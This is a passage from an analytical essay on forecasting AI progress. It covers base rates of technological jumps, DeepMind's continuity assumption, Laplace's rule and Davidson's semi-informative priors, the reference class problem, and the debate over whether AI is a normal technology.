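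All these rates come from cases that people suggested because they looked sudden, so AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The size of the bias depends on how well people spot jumps. If they are five times as likely to suggest a trend that contains a large, robust jump as one that doesn't, the 32% would correspond to about 9% of all trends. If they are ten times as likely, it would correspond to 4.5%. The bound is loose because other errors make the rates too low. AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history, and a real jump doesn't count as robust if the earlier records are poor.

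Even so, the investigation made Grace think that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. She had thought there were few because good examples were hard to find, but the team later came across many jumps in places where it hadn't particularly been looking.

### Sempere's attempt at a prior

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a jump in progress, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He considered 12 of the jumps big, which gives a 24% chance that a technology has a big jump at some point.

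To compare this with AI Impacts' results, he assumed that about a third of his 12 would prove large and robust if investigated thoroughly. That leaves four out of 50, or 8%. He suspected that this was too low, because requiring robustness excludes real jumps with poor records. His example was the fall in book prices after the printing press arrived in Europe. Grace left it out because prices had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

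Sempere then estimated how long the big jumps took to arrive. He left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying this by the chance of about 10% that a technology ever has a large, robust jump gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sempere took his factor of a third from AI Impacts' own 32%.

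One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the 32% figure didn't fit Sempere's list, because it was the share of strong candidates that passed every later test, and his list had been selected differently. Eight of his technologies overlapped with AI Impacts' cases. He had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of the seven. Using three-sevenths instead of a third raises the 8% to about 10%.

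The researcher still thought the true base rate for a single technology was substantially lower. Sempere's list included narrow items such as condoms and broad ones such as robotics, and a broad field contains many technologies, any of which could jump. Sempere found big jumps in 24% of both broad and narrow items, although a sample of 50 could easily be too small to reveal a real difference. The researcher also suggested that AI might be best treated as a broad field. In that case a jump somewhere in AI is fairly likely, but it might be in something like cancer diagnosis, which would worry safety researchers much less than a jump in predicting geopolitics.

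For AI, Sempere raised his figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does have one, a 2% chance of the jump happening each year. He mentioned GPT-3 as a possible jump in language models and admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. His figures for technologies in general imply about a 1% chance over ten years and his AI figures imply 5% or 6%, so most of the AI estimate comes from his view of AI rather than from the history.

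### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety planning draws on base rates like these. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the company intends to avoid severe harm from AI. They assume approximate continuity, meaning that general AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. They don't assume that abilities will improve smoothly over calendar time. If automated researchers multiplied the research effort by a hundred within a year, abilities could rise enormously that year without violating the assumption.

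Much of the plan depends on whether AI abilities improve smoothly. If they do, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare only for the abilities it can foresee over the next few increases in scale. If AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, then according to the plan, the company would very likely have missed some major problem. The plan can tolerate smaller surprises if they are rare, affect only narrow skills and don't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step.

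One argument from history is that large jumps are rare in fields where people work hard to make progress, because big research efforts split into many smaller ones. If all the parts have to work together, the parts that haven't improved limit the whole. If the parts can substitute for each other, a breakthrough in one adds little to the total. For example, if a hundred lines of research each contribute 1% of progress, a tenfold gain in one of them raises the total by only 9%.

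Shah and colleagues treat AI Impacts' investigation as a check on this argument and report that it found a relatively low base rate. That closely matches what AI Impacts wrote on an earlier page, where it called the base rate "extremely low" after verifying only about five examples and before finishing the investigation. The finished count is less reassuring. It also doesn't show that effort prevents jumps, which Grace lists as a question for future research, and the Manhattan Project produced one of the biggest jumps despite costing around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

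AI Impacts measures jumps against time, so its historical rates include jumps caused by a sudden increase in spending. Such a jump wouldn't necessarily break DeepMind's continuity assumption, which allows abilities to surge when inputs such as spending do. The historical rates may therefore overstate the risk that the assumption fails. But the assumption also offers less protection than its name suggests, because people who need months to check a new system still have a problem if the inputs surge. DeepMind's answer is that AI will have to do much of the safety work too, so that this work speeds up along with everything else.

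Their evidence from AI is more direct. They cite work that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Other work predicted scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computing power, but with errors of up to 20 points, so a model expected to score 50% could score 70%. In the literature on emergence, they found only a few cases where performance on a task rose from chance to over 90% in one step. In the two cases they describe, training compute had increased about tenfold or more.

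Shah and colleagues say a new paradigm could break the assumption of continuity by bringing different problems and a different rate of progress, and they would then have to rethink their whole plan. A new training method within the current paradigm could also perform much better than the old one from the start, though they consider this unlikely. They find threshold effects the most convincing argument for a future jump. For example, many abilities might appear together once a model can reason coherently for long enough. They still expect the effect to be small, because thresholds are common in other fields but jumps are rare. The flight and the missile give some reason to doubt this, since both jumps came from crossing a threshold.

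Their most practical worry is that outsiders could discover a better way to use a model already on sale. If a new prompting technique greatly increased what the model could do, millions of users might gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. The company can't choose when someone finds such a technique, as it can with a model's release.

### Laplace's rule for events that have never happened

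Past jumps provide a base rate, but nobody has built AGI yet, so there are no past successes to count. Dividing zero successes by seventy years of trying gives a probability of zero, which is too confident. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a better estimate.

Suppose that every year has the same chance *p* of success, that nobody knows what *p* is, and that before the first attempt all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average over all values of *p* is:

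*chance of n failures in a row = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)*

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that *m* more failures follow the *n* failures so far:

*chance of no success in the next m years = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)*

For a single year, the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2). According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. He therefore put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at one in 1,826,215.

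AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years without AGI, so the chance of none in the next ten years is 71/81, and the chance of AGI is about 12%. Another forecaster might start in 2012, when AlexNet's success turned the field towards large neural networks, and argue that earlier methods had no hope of working. After 14 years without AGI, the chance of none in the next ten is 15/25, so the chance of AGI is 40%. Changing the start date from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the forecast, even though the formula is the same.

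The 40% looks less plausible given what Laplace's rule predicts at the start of the count. With no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. A forecaster who started counting in 2012 would have been 91% sure of AGI by the end of 2022, and one who started in 1956 would have been equally sure of it by the end of 1966. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the rule ignores what people know at the start. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. This initial mistake matters less as the failures add up, but it still matters a lot after 14 years.

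The unit of time can also change the answer, a problem that Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* tries to fix. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% if each attempt lasts a year, 83% if each lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month. The unit hardly matters when the record is long. Counting the period since 1956 in months gives a 12.5% chance for the next ten years, almost the same as counting in years.

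### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to keep the simplicity of Laplace's rule without its absurd starting point. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a forecaster who knows when serious work on AI began, how much effort has gone into it and that it hasn't yet produced AGI, but knows nothing about how good current systems are.

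The forecaster first chooses the probability that the first attempt, or trial, succeeds. If this is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures:

*chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)*

The larger *v* is, the less each failure lowers the forecaster's initial estimate. If she starts at one in 100 and sees 50 failures, her estimate falls to one in 600 with *v* = 0.1, one in 150 with *v* = 1, and one in 105 with *v* = 10. Davidson thinks the first change is too large and the last too small, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the special case with *N* = 2 and *v* = 1.

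A more sensible first-trial probability makes the start date matter much less. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026, with *v* = 1 and one trial a year.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

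A forecaster who starts out thinking that success in any one year is very unlikely will learn little from a few decades of failure, so it hardly matters how many decades she counts. The hard part is choosing the probability of success on the first trial, and Davidson used several reference classes for this.

He considered the goals of serious scientific fields the most relevant class. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked successes. This gave a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He also looked at technologies that transformed work and society. Assuming there had been two of these in history, he concluded that the probability should be below 1/130. As another check, he noted that researchers were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success,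 there would be an implausible number of revolutions per decade, so he set a rough upper limit of 1/100.

Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of their notable open conjectures each year. This reference class had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least informative because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. He chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

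He then changed what counted as a trial. If the number of researchers is growing quickly, a calendar year contains more work now than it did in the 1960s, so he tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If that total grows by 4% a year, there are about four trials a year, and if it grows by 11%, there are more than ten. He also tried defining trials by increases in the computing power used for the largest systems. As of the end of 2020, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The computing-power estimate was higher partly because he gave half the weight to a later start date, when enough computing power to match a human brain first became affordable.

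He relied on intuition to give each of these units a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. This gave an overall probability of about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, and other inputs that he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. The forecast still depends on judgement, but the method makes it clear which judgements matter and makes it harder to get 40% just by choosing a convenient start date.

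When the explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of separate attempts with a constant chance of success. He compared his model with one in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. That model gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates differed by no more than a factor of two, because neither model assumes any knowledge of how many steps remain.

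One of his results still counters a common argument for expecting no change, that AGI has been "coming soon" for seventy years and never arrives. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. A forecaster who gives a very low probability must therefore have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries, or must use other evidence, such as how far today's systems are from AGI.

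The 8% figure is now mainly of historical interest. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still recommends the framework as a check on more detailed models, which may share the same errors. It puts the framework's central estimates for AGI around the middle of the century under the basic assumptions, and as early as the 2030s after accounting for the rapid growth in computing power.

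In 2021, Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high because the framework did not account for how far the best systems were from AGI. By late 2026, the same omission may well make them too low. Since 2020, AI has gone from GPT-3 to models that can complete a week of skilled software work. Yet with calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, those six years only reduce the yearly chance of AGI from one in 364 to one in 370.

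## Which past cases AI should be compared with

Davidson's starting probability for AGI depended on whether he compared AGI with scientific goals, transformative technologies or mathematical conjectures. Every forecaster who uses a base rate has to choose which past cases to use, and philosophers call the difficulty of justifying that choice the reference class problem.

Suppose a chef who has already owned one restaurant opens another in Leeds, and a bank wants to know how likely it is to last five years. Half of all new businesses in the area last that long, but only 40% of new restaurants do. Among restaurants with experienced owners, the figure is 65%. Two earlier restaurants at the same address failed within a year. The new restaurant belongs to all these classes, which give probabilities from 0% to 65%. A narrower class resembles the restaurant more closely but contains fewer cases,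 and the narrowest possible class contains only this restaurant, which has no record yet.

### Why no definition of probability removes the problem

People who define a probability as a frequency need a class to count. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that everyone else faces a version of the same problem. The classical definition, which Laplace used, divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, so someone has to decide what the cases are. If the cases are "open" and "closed", the restaurant has a 50% chance of being open, but if they are "open", "sold" and "bankrupt", the chance is a third. Other philosophers define a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, or as the support that evidence gives to a conclusion. They have to decide which features belong to the set-up, or which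 evidence to include.

Hájek argues that the reference class problem also affects subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If they allow any consistent set of beliefs, he says, their theory gives the bank no guidance. If they add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, and that is the reference class problem again. Forecasts about AI are degrees of belief, so his argument applies to them.

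Hájek suggests treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind, so that "40% given that it is a new restaurant" and "65% given an experienced owner" can both be true. But the bank still has to choose which figure to use when deciding whether to lend. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly concludes that the hard part in medicine is deciding which facts about a patient should constrain a doctor's beliefs.

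*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A bank with 10,000 restaurant loans, for example, can check which groupings predicted the failures. Someone forecasting the arrival of AGI can't do this because they have only one case.

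### Five candidate classes for AI

| Class | Past cases | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Large economic effects, after decades |
| Changes in the growth rate of the world economy | Farming, industry | Growth becomes many times faster |
| The evolution of human intelligence | One | A big lead in intelligence brings control over almost everything |
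| Predictions of utopia or doom | Religious prophecies, the comet scare of 1910 | Nothing much happens |
| Recent machine learning | Measured trends over the past decade or so | Abilities keep growing quickly, with unclear effects |

Electricity is the usual example of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. Factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, nearly four decades after Edison's station opened. According to the IMF (2025), such delays generally occur because the sectors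 that use a new technology are at first a small part of the economy, and because the full benefits require the rest of the economy to reorganise.

David and Wright also call the acceleration a discontinuity. A forecaster who takes electricity as the precedent for AI should therefore expect a long delay and then a fairly sharp rise, rather than slow growth throughout.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more dramatic comparison in a 2000 paper on long-run growth. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly steady growth, which he called growth modes. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once farming spread, and every 15 years in the faster decades of modern industry. The doubling time shrank by a factor of almost 300 the first time and about 60 the second. A similar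 step from 15 years would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, but described the evidence as weak. He thinks many competing firms would share the growth, and doesn't expect one company or machine to pull far ahead.

The estimated chance of a new growth mode depends heavily on the unit of time, as it did with Laplace's rule. Two changes of mode in about 10,000 years is a rate of 0.2% per decade. But Hanson found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, which is about eight doublings. If each doubling brings a one-in-eight chance of a new mode, and output doubles every 23 years at today's 3% growth rate, the chance is 5% to 6% per decade. The second figure seems more sensible because the time between modes shortened along with the doubling time, though it still rests on two transitions.

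Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution rests on a single case. It suggests that a species, or a machine, with a large enough lead in general intelligence ends up controlling the resources that others depend on. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to quantify this by estimating what share of species die out when a much more capable one appears. The cases include the large animals that disappeared soon after humans reached their continents and the island birds that invasive mammals killed off. The estimates range from 0% to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%.

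One objection to comparing AI with the rise of humans is that humans had no rivals with science and governments, whereas AI will arrive in a world full of them. Christiano objects that natural selection put little pressure on chimpanzees to build technology, so a small change in what it favored could bring a sudden gain. AI companies are already working as hard as they can on useful abilities, so he expects fewer easy gains to remain.

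People who group AI with failed prophecies usually expect very little to happen. In 1910, astronomers reported a poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's Comet, and some newspapers suggested that it might kill everyone on Earth, but the comet passed harmlessly. Predictions of human extinction would have a recorded success rate of zero however high the risk had been, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The success rate of a list of failed prophecies also depends on which predictions are included. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and a list of predictions of radical change would have to include him.

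Recent machine learning is the closest match for questions about what the next AI models will be able to do, because the same companies are using similar methods. It is much less useful for predicting what people will do with those models. In 2021, Kokotajlo made predictions about AI up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded.

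A forecaster can therefore use machine-learning trends for METR's time horizon and electricity for the productivity of hospitals without contradicting herself.

### The normal-technology argument, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow effects has roughly these steps:

1. AI changes society when people put it to use, and developing it isn't enough.
2. Building products, adopting them and adapting organisations and laws all take time.
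3. With earlier general-purpose technologies, the whole process took decades.
4. Most of the limits on its speed lay outside the technology, so improving the technology didn't remove them.
5. AI is similar in this respect, even if it learns to improve its own design.
6. Its large economic and social effects will therefore take decades too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so they were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They describe slow change as their median outcome and give no probabilities. A reader could accept all six steps of the argument as the most likely course and still see a 20% chance of much faster change.

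Their best evidence is for the fourth step. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals, which gives other hospitals good reason to be careful. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing had to wait until the previous one looked safe.

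Much of the dispute about current adoption comes from counting different things. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that surveys of doctors often count trivial uses such as typing up dictated notes. In the survey they cite, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They add that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are old by the field's standards, but the distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it still matters, because the reorganisation was the part of adopting electricity that took decades.

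### AI that can do research

The AI Futures Project thinks the fifth step fails in the cases that matter most. Its members argue that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. AI companies, governments and armed forces drive the project's scenario. Inside an AI company, few regulations restrict the use of new models, the staff are very good at using them, and adoption doesn't require persuading a cautious institution such as a hospital board. If the models can do AI research, the company can improve them quickly while the rest of the economy is still adapting to older versions.

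Using AI to design better AI is a real difference from electricity, since no dynamo ever designed a better dynamo. But faster research inside a company doesn't by itself have a large effect on society. The AI Futures Project's argument also requires the resulting AI to be capable enough to remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, saying that improving a system's design can't overcome limits that lie outside the system. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though its drawbacks are obvious.

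More capable AI could shorten some delays in developing and adopting technology more than others. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed partly reflect how much more data the software required. Better AI could reduce that delay. It could also write a hospital's safety case in an afternoon. However, if regulators want to know whether patients are alive five years after taking a drug, the trial lasts five years unless somebody changes the rule or finds an earlier sign that regulators trust. The normal-technology argument is strongest where most of the delay comes from waits like this one.

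Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improving AI isn't central to their disagreement with the AI Futures Project, but they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research is therefore relevant to their view. They also wrote there that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving self-improving AI, whereas Cotra now thinks that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress.

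*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may come gradually, but denies that this makes AI normal or continuous with past technologies. Farming took thousands of years to spread and still changed almost everything about how people lived. So even if AI's effects take decades, it doesn't follow that people will find it as easy to control as electricity.

### The dispute over the outside view

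Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these comparisons in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson took the outside view of the singularity, a supposed future period of runaway technological change. He grouped it with earlier changes in growth mode and used them to estimate how fast and how widely shared the next one might be.

Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works well when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as with student theses or textbooks like Kahneman's. He thought AI able to rewrite itself would be a new process, so he could infer little about it from the growth rates of farming and industry. To show how the method can go wrong, he used Plato's argument that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. Someone could class death with sleep and predict that the dead will wake because all sleepers so far have, but the resemblance is superficial,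 and biology is a much better guide to what happens after death.

Hanson answered that people should test their ideas on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Economists had tested their ideas about growth against a lot of data, while Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds had passed no such test. Yudkowsky was right that a shared mechanism matters more than resemblance. But his opponents can reasonably ask how he knows he has identified the mechanism, since a detailed theory of an unprecedented event can be completely wrong without anything happening to reveal it.

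In 2010, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. They would name a reference class, state its base rate and treat every objection as the kind of special pleading that the outside view is meant to correct. Freitas-Groff replies that a discussion should start with a base rate. The best forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research also tend to start with one.

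Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". By then people used it for counting past cases, extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for one's own biases and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Tetlock's evidence supports some of these methods, but people were using it to lend credibility to all of them. Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to say which method they were using. This seems right for AI, where the methods conflict. Someone who extends METR's trend and someone who distrusts strange ideas can both say they are taking the outside view, but they will make opposite forecasts.

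### What makes a class useful

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a good test for forecasts based on past cases, which is how closely the process behind those cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses do very well on this test. An insurer's estimate for a driver might change by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough to run a business. Political events do worse. In Tetlock's example, a forecaster estimating in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike past cases that they give no usable number.

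They can defend using electricity as a precedent for AI's economic effects while rejecting every precedent for extinction, because the process that slows adoption involves the same kinds of workers, managers and regulators as before. By their own test, though, the precedent gets weaker as AI takes over those people's work. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how quickly human managers reorganise an office, but a poor guide to how quickly AI managers would.

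A reference class also needs enough cases. Suppose five general-purpose technologies have arrived without causing runaway growth. Even if each had a 30% chance of causing it, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the five did. The problem is worse for changes in growth mode, which offer two cases, and for the evolution of intelligence, which offers one. The closest matches to advanced AI tend to come from the smallest classes.

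How a forecaster divides up the cases can matter as much as which class she chooses. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, starting from a standard prior for events that have never happened. With *n* inventions and no extinctions, the formula is:

*chance that the next invention causes extinction = 0.5/(n + 1)*

Depending on how we count, the same history gives results from about 0.6% to 6%. Counting around 80 separate inventions gives the low figure, and counting about seven broad categories gives the high one.

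Forecasters can best guard against this kind of flexibility by choosing the class, and the rule for what belongs in it, before working out the answer. Otherwise each side tends to pick the class that supports what it already believes, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Freitas-Groff's alternative is to collect many classes and publish the whole range of estimates. Different ways of combining them put the probability of human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six. This range can't settle the matter, but it does show that a pessimist has to rely on the comparison with what humans did to other animals. The more weight people give that comparison, the more worried about AI they should be.

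### A worked example with three classes

Take the question of whether world output will double within some four-year period before the end of 2040. A forecaster might consult three classes.

No general-purpose technology has ever done this. She gives the class a probability of 1%, since a few cases can't justify zero. For changes in growth mode, she uses the one-in-eight chance per doubling from above. Fourteen years is about 0.6 of a doubling at today's growth rate, which gives 8%. For machine-learning trends, she supposes that abilities keep growing until AI can do most research and office work, and puts the chance of such a boom at 40%. She then decides how far to trust each class. If she gives them weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, the result is:

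*0.60 × 1% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.15 × 40% = 8.6%*

The next table shows what happens if other forecasters accept the same three probabilities but weight them differently.

| Weight on general-purpose technologies | Weight on growth modes | Weight on machine-learning trends | Probability of a four-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 18.7% |

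Almost all the difference comes from the weight on machine-learning trends. Moving ten percentage points of weight from general-purpose technologies to machine-learning trends raises the estimate by 3.9 points, while moving them to growth modes raises it by only 0.7. The 40% for machine-learning trends also has the least historical basis of the three inputs, because nobody has seen an economy in which AI does most of the research. If she halves it, her estimate falls from 8.6% to 5.6%. Two people who start with these numbers would do better to debate the 40% and its weight than the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

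Her result also depends on how she combines the classes. Freitas-Groff reports both ordinary averages and geometric ones, which multiply the figures together and so give more influence to very small probabilities. A geometric average of her three probabilities, with the original weights, is 2.9%. The gap is wider in Freitas-Groff's data on species, where the ordinary average is 6.7% and the geometric average is 0.5%. The ordinary average is the right one if each weight is the probability that its class is the correct guide, because the chance of a boom is then found by multiplying each class's weight by its probability of a boom and adding the results.

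### "Nothing ever happens"

Some forecasters replace all of this with the popular online rule of thumb that nothing ever happens. The rule has merit because news reports make dramatic events sound more likely than they are, and someone who bets against every predicted war, collapse or breakthrough will win most of the bets. If one radical break occurs in ten years, someone who predicts every morning that the day will be ordinary is wrong once in about 3,650 days.

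A rule that is almost always right can still be no help to anyone who needs a warning. A 2022 essay by Scott Alexander describes a security guard who decides that every strange noise is the wind. He is almost always right, but a rock with "it's the wind" written on it would be just as accurate, and the owner hired him to notice the rare burglar.

Covid-19 tested reliance on base rates in early 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on 3 March that people had divided into "growthers", who extrapolated the exponential spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who thought the world rarely changes quickly and distrusted mathematical arguments. He said he didn't know which side was wiser, though his concerns were rising. The AI Futures Project cites the episode against people who dismiss risks from AI as speculative, while acknowledging that scares such as the one over the 1910 comet came to nothing.

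The base-raters were wrong to stop at the base rate. Suppose one alarming outbreak in 50 becomes a pandemic, so the odds start at 1:49. By early March the virus was spreading in many countries at once. If such spread is 50 times as likely in an outbreak that becomes a pandemic as in one that doesn't, the odds rise to 50:49, or about 51%. A forecaster could therefore have started from the base rate and still been stocking up on food by then, unless she was so sure that nothing ever happens that no evidence could change her mind.

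A good track record also can't show that the rule is safe, because mistakes about rare events barely change the Brier score. In a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%. They use the example to argue that nobody would notice if forecasters were greatly exaggerating the risk of extinction from AI. Understating the risk is also hard to detect, at least until the event happens.

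### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Cowen also took a side in the best-known argument about what to conclude from our inability to predict AI's effects. In March 2023 he wrote that AI was ending an unusually stable period of history and that nobody could foresee the result. He compared AI to the printing press, whose effects people at the time couldn't have predicted, and doubted that they would have gained by trying to stop it. He regarded human extinction as one distant possibility among many and thought that society should go ahead with AI.

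Alexander replied that Cowen was committing what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander argued that people who know nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%, so anyone who calls extinction unlikely must be relying on some knowledge. That month, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 33%.

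Cowen's position was better than the two-step version, because he didn't promise that things would go well. He argued that destruction is easier to imagine than creation, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they talk. He also argued that stopping is dangerous, because other countries, such as China, would carry on, and because a society that gives up on progress doesn't stay safe and comfortable. These might be good reasons for preferring one uncertain course to another, but the claims about China, stagnation and human psychology each need their own evidence. The claim that nobody can foresee anything about AI doesn't support them, since it would also mean that nobody can foresee a pause turning out badly.

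Alexander's 50% also has the weakness that Hájek found in the classical definition of probability, which is that the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Splitting probability equally gives catastrophe one half if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", one third if the alternatives are stagnation and prosperity, and less if the list includes more good outcomes. Complete ignorance therefore supports neither 50% nor 1%.

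The AI Futures Project makes a similar accusation against Narayanan and Kapoor, who call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They treat nuclear war as different, because further observation is unlikely to settle the size of the risk. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. A quarter of those on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%.

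Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a state restricts what people may do, it owes them a justification they can examine, and that a risk estimate experts can't explain doesn't provide one. They don't object to researchers or companies making such estimates, and they don't say that speculative risks are zero. Their argument is about when governments should use force, so it leaves open how dangerous AI is.

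## What a short trend can say about its own limits

For questions about the next few AI models, the closest reference class is the recent record of machine learning. A forecaster who extends that record has to decide how long the growth will last, because exponential growth always stops. Bacteria that double every hour in a dish, for example, run out of food within days. But past growth shows little sign of a ceiling until the ceiling is close.

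### Why early data rarely reveal a ceiling

The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

*S(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t₀* is the date when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t₀*, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the curve almost matches an exponential:

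*E(t) = K e^(r(t − t₀))*

Dividing the logistic curve by the exponential gives:

*S/E = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − S/K*

*shortfall from the exponential = (E − S)/E = S/K*

The shortfall therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. At 3% of the ceiling, the quantity is 3% below the exponential. If measurements scatter by about 30%, the bend is hard to see until the quantity reaches about 30% of the ceiling. The table assumes an early doubling time of four months.

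| Share of the ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Months since the quantity was at 3% | How many times larger it can still become |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 33 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 |
| 30% | 15 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 90% | 33 | 1.1 |

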